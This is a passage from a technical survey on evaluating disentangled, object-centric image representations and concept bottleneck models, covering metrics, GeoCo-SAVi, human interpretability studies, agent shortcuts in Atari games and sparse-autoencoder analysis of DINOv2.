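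Papers also compute the gap differently. The 2018 version used codes drawn at random from the encoder's distribution. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) uses the mean codes and sorts their values into 20 bins. *Disentanglement by means of action-induced representations* (2026) reports both versions and finds lower scores for the random draws because they are noisy.

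### Matching slots to objects

Slot models need another step before any of these scores make sense, because the disc may be in slot 3 in one picture and slot 5 in the next. A probe that always reads slot 3 would fail even if every slot described its object perfectly.

Kim and colleagues use the Hungarian algorithm to pair slots with labelled objects at the lowest total error. DCI needs an importance for every pair of slot and object, so *Evaluating Disentanglement of Structured Representations* (Dang-Nhu, 2021) alternates between fitting a predictor using the current slot order and reordering the slots in each picture to suit that predictor. A final predictor supplies the importances. Summing them by slot and object shows whether each slot holds one object, and summing them by latent and property shows whether the properties are separate within a slot.

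*Slot Contrastive Networks* (2020) had already built a table of importances for slots and objects, but Dang-Nhu notes that it did not allow for changes in slot order. The matching method can affect the result. His matching procedure and one based on mask overlap gave exactly the same order in 62% of images.

Dang-Nhu compared his object-level score with the usual measure of how well the masks group pixels, using two 2019 models, MONet and GENESIS, on Multi-dSprites. The maximum score in each column is 100.

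| Model | Pixel grouping | Object-level disentanglement |
|---|---|---|
| MONet, masks from its attention network | 95 | 52 |
| MONet, masks decoded from slots | 80 | 75 |
| GENESIS | 85 | 90 |
| GENESIS, trained on reconstruction alone | 96 | 64 |

The models with the best masks have the worst separation between slots. In the attention version of MONet, a separate network supplies the masks, so the slots do not need to encode them accurately. A high grouping score is therefore weak evidence about what the slots contain.

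GENESIS also reserves one part of each slot for the mask and another for the object's contents. The mask part had all of the importance for position and orientation, as intended, but it also had 40% of the importance for properties such as shape and colour. A mask is an outline, so the mask part has to contain the shape, and Dang-Nhu found the shape in the contents part too.

All these scores need the true value of each factor in each test picture. A renderer can supply these values, but photographs and robot footage rarely come with them. The scores also cover only the factors chosen for testing. When Chen, Li and colleagues tested models on dSprites, they scored size, rotation and position and treated shape as noise, so the gap did not directly penalise a latent that mixed shape with size.

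### Changing a variable and measuring the picture

The strongest test is to change one variable, decode the new code and measure the result. If x goes from 26 to 36, the centre of the disc's mask should move ten pixels to the right and nothing else should change. For a depth variable, the test has to use overlapping objects.

SlotAug makes such edits part of training. The model receives a picture and a command, such as a shift of a few pixels or a change of size or hue. Small networks turn the command into a vector and add it to every slot. The decoder must then output the whole picture with that change applied, which requires no labels. At test time, a user gives the command to a single slot. This works because the decoder draws each slot separately, so an edit learned on all slots together also works on one.

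Kim and colleagues also tested whether edits can be undone. They gave an object a command and its inverse eight times in a row, then measured how far the object and its slot had moved from where they started. Adding commands that change nothing to the training, along with a penalty on any difference between the original slot and the restored one, reduced the position error from 0.14 to 0.01 and the distance between the original and final slots from 50.8 to 0.25. The version trained without these additions carried out individual commands well, so testing a single edit would not have revealed the problem.

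SlotAug covers only properties that someone can change in a whole image, so it has no command for shape or material. Kim and colleagues also report that the slots remain sensitive to an object's position. The method lets a user reliably move an object, but it does not produce a separate variable for the object's position.

### GeoCo-SAVi

ISA has such a variable, but Huang and colleagues found that it often means different things for different objects. The position may not match the centre of the drawn object, and two objects with the same scale can be drawn at different sizes. Huang and colleagues built GeoCo-SAVi (September 2026) to fix this.

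ISA is trained only to reproduce the picture accurately. If the position it stores for every cube is three pixels too far left, the decoder can learn to draw cubes three pixels further right. The error shows up only when someone gives a cube's position to a sphere, which is then drawn too far left because the decoder learned the correction only for cubes.

#### A decoder that has to obey the scale

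ISA's decoder can learn to cancel the effect of the scale variable s. It draws each object in coordinates relative to the object's position p and scale s, so the object should grow with s. But an ordinary convolution combines neighbouring pixels and can recover s from the difference between their relative coordinates.

GeoCo-SAVi removes this clue by making the spacing between each convolution's sampling points proportional to s. If the reference scale is 0.2, the points are one pixel apart for an object with s = 0.2 and two pixels apart for an object with s = 0.4. The spacing in relative coordinates is then the same for both objects, so the convolutions compute the same values and draw the same shape at twice the size.

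Huang and colleagues prove that, on an ideal, continuous image without borders, each slot's raw mask values move and scale exactly as specified. The result holds only approximately for real images, which have pixels and borders. The final masks also depend on competition between slots. When one object grows, the others keep their old mask values and may still be assigned some of the pixels it should cover.

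#### Calibration

The decoder could still draw every cube off centre, so training adds three calibration losses:

- The overlap loss penalises pairs of slots that attend to the same patches.
- The position loss penalises the distance between p and the centre of the drawn mask.
- The transplant loss is the penalty on appearance swaps that shift an object's centre or change its radius.

In the position loss, gradients reach the mask but not p, so this loss moves the drawing to the position given by p and cannot shift p to match the drawing.

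The transplant loss covers combinations that never occur in the data and so have no correct image for comparison. It also encourages the new mask to keep the donor's compactness, defined as area divided by squared radius, so a thin bar should stay thin in its new place.

On Obj3D, a set of 64 by 64 pictures of coloured solids, training uses reconstruction alone for the first 15,000 of 70,000 updates. The overlap and position losses start then, and the transplants start after 40,000 updates.

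#### Results on Obj3D

Huang and colleagues trained ISA, SlotAug and GeoCo-SAVi with the same capacity and number of updates. GeoCo-SAVi reconstructed pictures as well as ISA, with a PSNR of 44.2 against 44.1. The distances in the table are measured on a grid from −1 to 1, where one pixel is about 0.03.

| Measure | Ideal | ISA | SlotAug | GeoCo-SAVi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position variable to drawn centre | 0 | 0.105 | 0.048 | 0.011 |
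| Position variable to reference centre | 0 | 0.102 | 0.058 | 0.044 |
| Drawn centre to reference centre | 0 | 0.042 | 0.036 | 0.039 |
| Response of radius to scale | 1 | 0.09 | 0.54 | 1.03 |
| Shift after an appearance swap | 0 | 0.044 | 0.032 | 0.012 |

ISA's position variable is about three pixels from the centre of the object it draws, and GeoCo-SAVi's is a third of a pixel away. The gain is smaller when measured against the reference centres because all three models draw objects slightly out of place. The reference centres are also approximate. Obj3D has no official masks, so Huang and colleagues derived them from colour and motion.

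The response to scale is the slope of log radius against log command, measured with commands from 0.5 to 1.5. With a slope of 0.09, halving the scale command reduces the radius only to 94% of its original value (0.5^0.09). The radius falls to 49% with GeoCo-SAVi, which has a slope of 1.03, and to 69% with SlotAug, which has a slope of 0.54.

Huang and colleagues also compared each edited mask with the mask the edit should have produced, using the F1 score, which is twice the area the two masks share divided by the sum of their areas. The numbers in brackets are the scores for leaving the mask unchanged.

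| Edit | ISA | SlotAug | GeoCo-SAVi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move | 86.4 (34.6) | 90.8 (33.6) | 93.3 (37.0) |
| Resize | 62.8 (62.5) | 82.2 (63.5) | 92.7 (63.5) |
| Swap appearance | 75.7 (69.5) | 78.2 (77.8) | 91.1 (80.0) |

ISA scores 62.8 for resizing, barely above the bracketed score of 62.5 for doing nothing. This baseline is high because an object left unchanged still overlaps much of its target. If a disc should shrink to half its radius but stays the same size, it covers four times the target's area and scores 2 × 1/(1 + 4) = 40%. When the radius should change by a factor of 0.75, 1.25 or 1.5, the unchanged disc scores 72%, 78% or 62%, and the average of all four is 63%. SlotAug also scores barely above its baseline for appearance swaps, though it was not trained to make them.

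The target masks are transformed versions of each model's own masks, so a model with badly shaped masks could still score well. To check this, Huang and colleagues cut objects out of the original pictures and pasted them where the edit should have put them. Around the edited object, GeoCo-SAVi's PSNR was 30.9 for resizing, compared with 24.3 for ISA. For appearance swaps it was 24.4, compared with 23.3, a much smaller gain than the mask scores suggest. GeoCo-SAVi puts the new object in the right place at the right size, but draws its surface only slightly better than ISA does.

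#### Which parts matter

| Part removed or replaced | Measure | Without it | Full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale-steered convolutions | Response of radius to scale | 0.72 | 1.03 |
| Overlap loss | Overlap of attention between slots | 0.0077 | 0.0007 |
| Position loss | Position variable to drawn centre | 0.0175 | 0.0107 |
| Transplant loss | Shift after an appearance swap | 0.0305 | 0.0124 |
| Penalty on faint mask edges | Shift after an appearance swap | 0.0215 | 0.0124 |

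With ordinary convolutions, GeoCo-SAVi still reaches a slope of 0.72, compared with 0.09 for ISA, so most of the improvement in scale comes from the rest of the method, presumably the calibration losses. The position variable stays fairly accurate without the position loss, probably because the transplant loss also ties the drawn centre to p.

An old, simple compositor is about as controllable as the special convolutions once training calibrates it. Huang and colleagues also tested a decoder that draws each object on a fixed canvas, then moves and resizes the result, as Attend, Infer, Repeat did in 2016. This version had a slope of 0.98 and a smaller shift after appearance swaps (0.010), but its reconstruction PSNR was lower (43.5, compared with 44.2).

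#### Results on MOVi-C

Huang and colleagues also compared GeoCo-SAVi with STAITUS on the 250 validation videos of MOVi-C, a harder dataset.

| Measure | Ideal | STAITUS | GeoCo-SAVi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position variable to drawn centre | 0 | 0.087 | 0.028 |
| Position variable to true centre | 0 | 0.342 | 0.240 |
| Response of radius to scale | 1 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Move, F1 over a whole video | 100 | 75.3 | 86.5 |
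| Resize, F1 over a whole video | 100 | 72.1 | 84.9 |
| Swap appearance, F1 over a whole video | 100 | 45.2 | 74.0 |

In frames 64 pixels wide, GeoCo-SAVi's position variable is less than one pixel from the centre of what the model draws but almost eight pixels from the centre of the real object. The larger error is probably due to poor grouping. If a slot covers half an object, or parts of two, its position can match its mask exactly without matching any object. On a measure of how well the masks separate the objects, where 1 is perfect, GeoCo-SAVi scored 0.19 and STAITUS 0.16.

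Edits can therefore work well on a region that is not an object. They also work less well than on Obj3D, since halving the scale leaves 54% of the radius. STAITUS scores 45.2 for appearance swaps, slightly below the 47.2 it would score if the mask were left unchanged.

GeoCo-SAVi has no depth variable and no model of occlusion, which Huang and colleagues list as future work. Its single scale stretches an object equally in both directions, so it can't make a box wider without making it taller. If one object hides half of another, the position loss ties p to the centre of the visible half. Their tests cover only the decoder, not a controller trained on the code.

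### A checklist for faults

Several faults produce the same symptom, so the tests in this table serve to tell them apart.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Test that reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| A probe reads size from the scale variable, but changing the variable does not resize the object | The decoder takes size from the appearance vector | Try several scales and fit the slope of log radius against log scale |
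| A probe reads position from the appearance vector | Leakage, or a correlation between position and appearance in the data | Repeat the probe on pictures where the factors vary independently, then swap appearance vectors and measure any shift |
| The classifier used in training finds no leak, but swapped pictures have the wrong appearance | The encoder learned to fool that classifier | Train a new classifier on the finished code |
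| A linear probe recovers every factor, but the DCI disentanglement score is near 0 | Each latent mixes several factors | Change one latent at a time and see which properties change |
| The mutual information gap is high, but one latent changes everything | A single latent holds all the factors | Check that latent's row in the DCI table |
| Masks look right, but probes on the slots fail | The slot order changes between pictures | Match slots to objects before training the probe |
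| An edit gets a moderate F1 score, but the picture looks the same | The unchanged mask already overlaps the target | Score the unchanged mask as a baseline |
| The position variable matches the drawn centre but not the real object | The slot covers part of an object, or parts of several | Compare the drawn centre and mask with independent labels |
| One edit works, but the object degrades after several | Each edit also alters other information in the slot | Apply an edit and its inverse repeatedly and measure the difference |
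| Swapping two depths changes nothing | The objects do not overlap, or the decoder ignores depth | Repeat the swap on overlapping objects |

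## Whether factorised codes help people understand a model and its decisions

Researchers had used disentanglement scores for several years before anyone compared them with what people understand. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction* (Ross, Chen and colleagues, 2021) made that comparison with a task in which people adjust the values in a code by hand.

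### Rebuilding a picture with sliders

Each participant saw two pictures that the same decoder had drawn from different codes. One was the target, and the other had a slider for each entry in its code. The participant moved the sliders to make the pictures match, which was always possible because the decoder had drawn both. For dSprites, where each picture shows one white shape on black, the two shapes had to overlap by 90%. Participants could skip a target after trying for 30 seconds.

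Ross and colleagues compared three five-entry codes. One contained the true factors (shape, rotation, size, and horizontal and vertical position), and the other two came from a VAE and a plain autoencoder. They repeated the test on curves made by adding a sine wave to a straight line, with slope, height, amplitude, frequency and phase as the factors. For each dataset, 15 people recruited online tried all three codes, with five targets per code.

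| Data | Code | DCI disentanglement | Targets rebuilt | Difficulty, 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | True factors | 1.00 | 75% | 4.2 |
| dSprites | VAE | 0.40 | 51% | 6.2 |
| dSprites | Autoencoder | 0.14 | 15% | 6.9 |
| Curves | True factors | 1.00 | 83% | 4.0 |
| Curves | VAE | 0.40 | 63% | 4.1 |
| Curves | Autoencoder | 0.21 | 34% | 5.9 |

The two VAEs have the same disentanglement score, but people found the one for curves about as easy as the true factors and the one for shapes almost as hard as the autoencoder. Comments from students who thought aloud during the task suggest a reason. The VAE for curves had one slider that changed the slope and another that changed the height. A participant using the VAE for shapes said two sliders were "moving the object in the diagonal way", and had to experiment to place the shape. This is like the rotated code that no set of pictures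 can rule out. An average score does not show which factors a code mixes, and people seem to have more trouble with some mixtures than others.

Participants could also finish the task without understanding what the sliders did. Some watched the match percentage and nudged each slider until the number stopped rising. One said this took so little thought that they could hold a conversation at the same time. Some of the autoencoder's successes probably came from this method, so the gap in understanding may be wider than the table shows.

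On handwritten digits, whose true factors are unknown, each participant used only one code. People rebuilt 38% of the targets with an autoencoder, 40% with a VAE and 62% with a β-TCVAE, a variant trained to make its latents independent. The best result, 73%, came from a version trained with digit labels that had a separate control for choosing the digit. Ross and colleagues excluded anyone who failed on all seven targets, which makes the worst codes look better than they were. With ten entries per code, they kept 88% of the participants who used the labelled version but only 42% of those who used the autoencoder.

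They also tried a simpler task, in which participants saw example pictures for low, medium and high values of one entry and then judged its value in a new picture. The scores did not show which models were easier to understand. On the curves, people were right 81% of the time with the autoencoder and 65% with the true factors. A rotation near zero looks the same as one near a full turn, so even a perfect rotation variable produces confusing examples. The autoencoder's examples for a given level sometimes looked so alike that participants could match the new picture to them by eye. Papers on disentanglement often present rows of pictures in which one latent changes, and this result suggests that such rows are poor evidence of what people understand.

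The study used one small object on an empty background, without depth or occlusion. The 75% on dSprites is also a best case, because the researchers supplied the factors. The best code learned without labels reached 51% on those pictures. A scene would need many more sliders. With 24 latent particles and six named numbers for each, a user would have 144 sliders, not counting those for appearance. Ross and colleagues suspect that people cannot understand a code with 100 entries unless only a few matter at a time. Dividing a code by object might meet that condition, since a user could adjust one object and ignore the rest.

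### People and named concepts since 2025

More recent human studies are mostly about concept bottleneck models, which first predict named concepts, such as "black wings", and then use them to classify the picture. A user can correct a predicted concept and see whether the classification changes.

*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) observed experts and lay people making such corrections. The experts divided their changes almost evenly between correcting errors and adjusting features, and they made fewer changes as the study went on. They said they gave little weight to the model's predictions. Lay people with an accurate model mostly switched concepts on or off, and their recall of the concepts eventually rose. The study interprets this as a sign that people were learning how the model behaved, though it cannot entirely rule out that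 they lost interest.

People can notice when a model gets a concept wrong, but they often leave the mistake uncorrected. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026), the odds that a participant changed any concept were about five times higher when the model had got one wrong. The fitted odds imply that a typical participant changed a concept on about 12% of trials with a wrong concept and 3% of the others. Excluding participants who never changed a concept, the figures are about 35% and 10%.

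*DisParQ* (2026) comes closer to codes learned without labels. It finds concepts for object parts in a self-supervised vision model, and 120 participants tried to match each concept to one of four regions in a new picture. They chose correctly 69% of the time, compared with 60% and 52% for concepts from two other methods and 25% or less for guessing. But recognising a part is easier than predicting what a model will do with it. None of these three studies tested separate variables for position and depth.

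### Auditing a classifier

If a controller receives only named variables, an auditor can work out what each one contributed to a decision. Suppose a robot arm reaches left whenever

0.1 × (32 − x) − depth

is positive. For the disc at x = 26 and depth 0.2, position contributes 0.6 and depth −0.2, so the total is 0.4 and the arm reaches left. Setting x to 36 changes the total to −0.6, and the arm reaches right. The auditor can also delete a variable, retrain the controller and see whether it still works.

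*Object-Centric Concept-Bottlenecks* (2025) applies this kind of arithmetic to real photographs. Its method, OCB, works in three stages:

1. A pretrained detector proposes boxes around objects. OCB drops boxes that are too small, too large, uncertain or nearly identical to a better one, and keeps at most a fixed number.
2. SpLiCE, a method built on the image-and-text model CLIP, describes the whole photograph and each cropped box with a few active concepts from a large vocabulary.
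3. OCB combines these descriptions, and a linear layer classifies the photograph from the result.

Only the linear layer needs training. OCB gets its objects from either Mask R-CNN, which learned from labelled objects, or SAM, so it does not test an encoder trained without labels. It also discards the objects' bounding-box coordinates, so the classifier has no position or depth variable.

The baseline uses SpLiCE on the whole photograph only. A second baseline allows more active concepts, to match the number OCB uses. COCOLogic is a new test with ten classes, such as "Pair of Pets", defined by rules about which objects are present or absent and how many there are. The first three rows of the table give mean average precision and the last two give accuracy.

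| Test | Whole image | Whole image, more concepts | Objects from SAM | Objects from Mask R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL-VOC | 82.4 | 82.9 | 84.4 | 85.8 |
| COCO, broad categories | 84.7 | 86.3 | 86.9 | 87.3 |
| COCO, fine categories | 59.2 | 61.7 | 63.3 | 64.1 |
| SUN397, types of scene | 74.8 | 74.9 | 75.1 | 75.3 |
| COCOLogic | 58.8 | 60.0 | 62.4 | 68.8 |

Objects help most on COCOLogic, but much of the ten-point gain depends on the detector, Mask R-CNN, which had learned to detect the categories that define the COCOLogic classes. With the general-purpose SAM, the gain over the baseline of equal capacity is 2.4 points.

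The way OCB combines objects also affects what an auditor can recover. If concepts are summed over objects, a photograph of a red cup and a blue plate gives the same result as one of a blue cup and a red plate: "red", "blue", "cup" and "plate", once each. An explanation that lists "red" and "cup" therefore does not show that the cup was red. Keeping a separate list for each object avoids this, but with seven objects and the whole image, it gives the classifier eight times as many inputs. It also generally scored lower than taking the sum or the maximum. The maximum did best overall, but like the sum, it makes concepts harder to trace back to objects.

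*Object-Centric Concept-Bottlenecks* measures accuracy and illustrates its explanations with examples. In one, the whole-image description includes "pelican", and the object descriptions add that there are two. The paper does not test whether people can use such explanations to predict what the classifier will do or to correct it.

### A Pong agent that followed its opponent

In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) built agents called SCoBots for nine Atari games. A SCoBot starts from named variables for each object's type, position, size and colour. Fixed formulas turn these into relations, such as the vertical distance between two objects. A small neural network learns to play from the relations, and the researchers then convert it into a decision tree, which chooses the moves.

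In Pong, the tree's decision depended mostly on the vertical distance between the agent's paddle and the opponent's, and only slightly on the ball. This worked because the game moves the opponent's paddle to follow the ball. Over 100,000 frames of random play, the correlation between the vertical positions of the opponent's paddle and the ball was 99.6%. The ball also flickers on the screen, so the opponent's paddle may be the more reliable guide.

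Delfosse and colleagues checked this explanation by hiding the opponent, which kept playing. Scores fell to the level of random play for both the SCoBot and an ordinary deep agent trained on pixels. Importance maps for the deep agents had highlighted both paddles and the ball, which suggested sensible play. Hiding a paddle also gives an agent an unfamiliar picture, which could explain part of the drop. Another version of the game avoids this problem by keeping the opponent visible but stopping its movement after it returns the ball. Delfosse and colleagues treat the results from both versions as evidence against the maps.

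To fix this, the researchers removed the opponent from the list of objects and trained again. The new agent could play with or without a visible opponent. Its average score in ordinary Pong was 17.5, compared with 17.2 before the change and 16.4 for the deep agent.

Delfosse and colleagues took the object positions from OCAtari, a tool that reads objects from the game's memory, rather than from an unsupervised encoder, so the positions were almost exact. To simulate a less accurate source, they hid each object 5% of the time and added random errors with a standard deviation of three pixels. Neural versions of the agents, not converted to trees, learned about as well with these changes as without them on every game except Kangaroo. Independent random errors are probably easier to handle than those of a learned encoder, which can depend on what else is nearby. Delfosse and colleagues also mention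 earlier work in which replacing OCAtari with an unsupervised extractor after training reduced performance somewhat.

To perform well, the decision trees needed relations between objects as inputs, as well as named positions. A tree compares one number at a time with a threshold, so it would have to test many pairs of heights to determine whether the ball is above the paddle. With the vertical distance as an input, one comparison is enough. Removing the relations made the trees perform worse on six of the nine games but significantly affected the neural versions on only one, because a network can subtract one position from another itself.

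#### Shortcuts in rendered scenes

In *Weakly supervised concept Bottleneck Learning*, Tiwari, Schwalbe and Finzel (2026) look for similar shortcuts using slots instead of game memory. Their model, D-OCB, divides each slot into named blocks for properties such as colour and shape. It learns these blocks mainly by reconstructing pictures, with concept labels for a small share of the data. A separate program then learns logical rules over the named properties, and its errors do not change the encoder.

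D-OCB was tested on CLEVR-Hans3, which has three classes of rendered scenes. In the training pictures, each class comes with an irrelevant property (a certain shape may always have a certain colour, for example), but this link is absent from the test pictures. An ordinary network scored 100% on the training pictures and 70.3% on the test pictures. D-OCB, with DINO features as input and labels for 5% of the data, scored 98.2% and 97.0%.

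A model trained with labels for every concept still fell from 98.5% to 81.7% in the same comparison, so full labelling does not guarantee this result. A small gap between the two scores can also be misleading, because both may be low. With 1% of the labels and a simpler image network, D-OCB scored 36.0% and 35.3%, hardly better than guessing among three classes.

### Where latent particles failed a robot arm

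In *When Object-Centric World Models Meet Policy Learning*, Ferraro, Nakano and colleagues (2025) tested whether particles learned without labels make a good basis for control. They started from DDLP, the video version of latent particles, and made its predictions depend on the robot's actions. The result, DLPWM, is a world model, which predicts what will happen after each action so that a controller can be trained on the predictions. They compared it with DreamerV3, a world model with one undivided code for the whole scene.

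The particle model reconstructed scenes better than DreamerV3 on LPIPS, a measure of visual difference where lower is better. On a simulated cube-lifting task, it scored 0.038 and DreamerV3 scored 0.050. A harder task used cubes, rings and L-shaped blocks in three colours, with two of the nine shape and colour combinations kept out of training. On those two combinations, the particle model scored 0.064 and DreamerV3 scored 0.096. The two models' predictions over 15 steps were about equally good.

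The controllers trained on particles nevertheless did worse than DreamerV3 at lifting the cube. They learned to reach it within about 100,000 steps but struggled to grasp and lift it. This happened with two networks for combining the particles, each trained from two random seeds.

To find out why, Ferraro and colleagues examined 39 moments from ten episodes when the arm touched the object. They tracked the object's position, scale and appearance variables for ten frames before and after each contact. All three began to change up to ten frames before contact, as the arm came close, although they should have stayed steady until the arm touched the object. The crop around the cube may have started to include part of the gripper, so that the encoder described a mixture of the two. The controller would then receive values in which the cube seemed to move or grow just as the arm needed its exact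 position.

Ferraro and colleagues call this shift a key driver of unstable learning in their abstract, but in the text they present the link as a hypothesis, which is all the evidence supports. They could test it by giving the controller the simulator's true positions near each contact. If grasping then succeeded, the shift would be the likely cause. If not, the cause might be the predictions of contact or the networks that combine the particles.

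As a remedy, they propose giving the controller a running average of each particle as well as its current value. This would smooth out a disturbance that lasts one frame. But if each new frame has a weight of 0.2, the average includes 89% of a constant shift after ten frames, so it would not remove a shift that lasts as long as the one they measured.

The failure does not rule out particles for robot control, since the controllers trained on *3D-DLP* particles could stack blocks after learning from demonstrations.

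### From readable variables to explained decisions

It is tempting to argue that if a model's variables are readable, its decisions are explained. The argument needs four premises:

- Each variable has the right value for the property it is named after.
- The decision takes nothing else from that variable.
- No other input affects the decision.
- A person can follow the rule that combines the variables.

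The Pong agent nearly meets all of them, but this is partly because the game's memory supplied accurate positions with nothing else mixed in.

#### Whether the values are right

Ferraro and colleagues' particles show that a position can be wrong just before contact, but values can also be wrong routinely. In *Weakly Supervised Concept Learning for Object-centric Visual Reasoning*, a slot model with labels for 1% of its pictures named the right colour only 21.8% of the time. A program could still learn the rule "contains a yellow sphere" from the model's output, but it ran out of time on "large blue sphere and small yellow sphere" until the model had labels for about a quarter of the pictures.

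A defender can reply that a wrong value still explains the decision. If the arm reached left because the code placed the disc at x = 26, that explanation holds even if the disc was really at x = 40, and the auditor now knows what to repair. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a classifier that chose "barbershop" because its concept for a barbershop sign was active, although there was no such sign in the picture. Deleting the concept corrected the answer.

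This is a good reply when someone can compare the value with the picture. It is weaker when the error is small or brief, such as when a cube's encoded position drifts slightly for ten frames. Someone who reads the code might then conclude that the arm missed because the cube moved, when the cube had stayed still.

#### Whether the decision uses something extra

Leakage allows a decision to depend on information that its named inputs do not seem to contain. Suppose a variable called "red" is 0.91 for red cubes and 0.93 for red spheres. A user would read both values as "red", but a classifier that computes 100 × (red − 0.92) gets −1 for cubes and +1 for spheres, so it can tell the shapes apart. If the user then confirms that a cube is red by setting the value to 1, the result rises to +8 and the classifier treats the cube as a sphere. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes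 how correcting a concept can lower accuracy in this way, because the correction overwrites the extra information.

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) shows that a classifier can depend heavily on such information. The study retrained several models after shuffling the concept labels among the pictures, so that the concepts no longer carried any information about the picture or its class. A classifier that relies on the concepts' meaning should then do no better than chance. The study's own model passed the leakage tests, but LF-CBM, a model that needs no hand-labelled concepts, leaked strongly through its continuous values.

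One remedy is to round the values. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes a version that passes only yes-or-no concepts to the classifier. In the example, both values of "red" become 1 and the clue about shape disappears. Rounding works less well for positions, because they need many possible values. Rounding to whole pixels removes anything hidden in the fractions, but a code could still carry extra information by shifting every sphere one pixel to the left.

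#### Whether other inputs reach the decision

The most obvious other input in a factorised scene code is the appearance vector, which can also encode position, as it did in iSEE. The designer can withhold this vector, as Delfosse and colleagues withheld the opponent, but only if the task does not depend on what objects look like.

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that excluding unnamed information often reduces accuracy too much. In a bird identification task with only 22 named concepts, a model restricted to those concepts was right 47.6% of the time, while a model with 500 additional unnamed values was right 73.3% of the time. The second model was trained partly by setting the named concepts to their true values and penalising wrong answers, which encouraged its classifier to use those concepts. Correcting its concepts still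 improved its answers.

He also compared the five largest weights for each type of bird. On average, the two models shared 4.3 of the five, close to the 4.5 shared by two training runs of the restricted model. He concludes that both models use the concepts in much the same way, and asks why only one should count as interpretable.

The inputs with the largest weights can contribute less in total than many inputs with small weights. For example, five named inputs that contribute 1 each add up to 5, while 500 unnamed inputs that contribute 0.02 each add up to 10. The unnamed inputs must matter a great deal for some birds, since accuracy is almost 26 points higher with them.

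Espinosa Zarlenga replies that an incomplete list of concepts cannot fully explain a model's predictions, even if the model has no leakage. This conflates explaining why a bird belongs to its species with explaining a classifier's answer. Twenty-two concepts may be too few to explain the species, but if they are the classifier's only inputs, they do account for its answer, including a wrong one. He argues more persuasively that a partial explanation of an accurate model may be more useful than a complete explanation of a model that is wrong more than half the time. An auditor who accepts a partial explanation for the sake of accuracy should report how much of each decision came from unnamed inputs.

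#### Whether a person can follow the rule

A controller's decisions can be hard to understand even when its inputs are readable. Ferraro and colleagues' controllers received named positions and sizes, but a neural network combined them, so the names alone do not explain why the arm failed to close on the cube. A SCoBot's decision tree is easier to follow because each step is a comparison. In Skiing, for example, it moves right when a flag is more than 15 pixels away.

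When the rule is too complicated to read, an auditor can change one variable at a time and see how the decision changes. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* did this for thousands of bird photographs. Correcting concepts raised accuracy from 76.5% to 83.2%. A control that made the same number of corrections but shuffled the concept names indicated that the gain depended on what the names meant. But the corrections also made 9.9% of the previously right answers wrong. On the usual test set of 5,794 photographs, that means they fixed about 830 answers and broke about 440. Stronger edits did much more damage. An auditor who tried one bird and saw the expected change could easily have missed these errors.

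A person may be able to follow an agent's rule and still not know the most useful thing about it, which is why the agent learned it. The Pong tree showed that the agent tracked its opponent, but Delfosse and colleagues had to study the game to learn why that worked. In Kangaroo, the player is meant to climb to a captured joey, but the agents stayed on the bottom floor punching monkeys because this earned more points than the rescue. They reached the joey only after the researchers added a reward for getting closer to it.

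## Recovering the same factors from encoders that were not built to separate them

Factorised models reserve separate variables for position, appearance and depth before training. The alternative is to look for these factors in an encoder already trained for general use, commonly DINOv2. Its base-size version turns each image patch into 768 numbers with no assigned meanings, but it works on ordinary photographs, where most factorised models still perform poorly.

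### Probes and sparse autoencoders

A linear probe predicts a property from a feature vector f as w·f + c, with weights w learned from labelled examples. For depth, the labels are distances. A probe can therefore find only properties that someone has chosen and labelled.

A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It learns a dictionary of directions dᵢ, usually many more than f has entries, and rewrites each feature vector as a sum of a few of them:

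z = relu(E(f − b)) and f̂ = b + Σ zᵢdᵢ.

E is a learned matrix, b is a learned offset, and relu sets negative values to zero. In the basic version, training minimises

L = ‖f − f̂‖² + λ Σ zᵢ,

where the first term measures reconstruction and the second penalises activity. Many newer versions drop the penalty and keep only the K largest activations.

In a made-up example, features have two entries and the dictionary has three directions of length 1: (1, 0) for "fur", (0, 1) for "grass" and (0.6, 0.8) for "far away". The vector (1.2, 1.6) is twice the third direction, at a penalty of 2λ. It is also 1.2 times the first plus 1.6 times the second, at a penalty of 2.8λ. Both sums are exact, so training favours "far away", which has the smaller penalty. This is how a dictionary can hold more concepts than the features have entries. But if the patch shows fur and grass, the label "far away" is wrong,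 and neither term of the objective reveals the mistake.

The two tools can also be combined by replacing f with its reconstruction, which turns w·f into a constant plus Σ zᵢ(w·dᵢ). For example, a direction with an average activation of 0.5 and w·dᵢ = 0.4 adds 0.2 to the probe's average prediction. These contributions give a way to rank directions by their importance for a task.

### Thirty-two thousand directions in DINOv2

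Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, trained a sparse autoencoder with 32,000 directions on the base-size DINOv2, using 1.4 million ImageNet photographs. The autoencoder uses eight directions per patch and accounts for more than 88% of the variance in the features. Ordinary sparse autoencoders tend to find different directions in each training run. To make the results more repeatable, Fel and colleagues required every direction to be a weighted average of real feature vectors.

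#### Three kinds of depth cue

DINOv2 trains without depth labels, yet simple probes can estimate depth from its features. To find out what such a probe uses, Fel and colleagues ranked the directions by their importance for depth and examined the top 100. They altered pictures in five ways and recorded how each direction's activation changed. The alterations were a local median filter that suppresses shadows, an overall blur, a high-pass filter that keeps fine lines, an edge enhancement and a warp that distorts perspective. On a two-dimensional map of the responses, the directions formed three clusters:

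- Perspective directions responded to the warp and the high-pass filter. They mark converging lines.
- Shadow directions responded mainly to the median filter.
- Texture directions responded to the blur and the median filter. They mark places where fine detail gives way to smooth areas.

Many directions had mixed responses, and the median filter affects two of the three families, so the boundaries between the families are rough. The test also shows only what activates a direction. Fel and colleagues did not, for example, delete the shadow directions and check whether the depth estimates got worse in the expected way.

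The families are cues from which a later network can estimate distance. Unlike the depth variable in a factorised code, no entry in them holds the distance of a particular object.

#### Position in two dimensions

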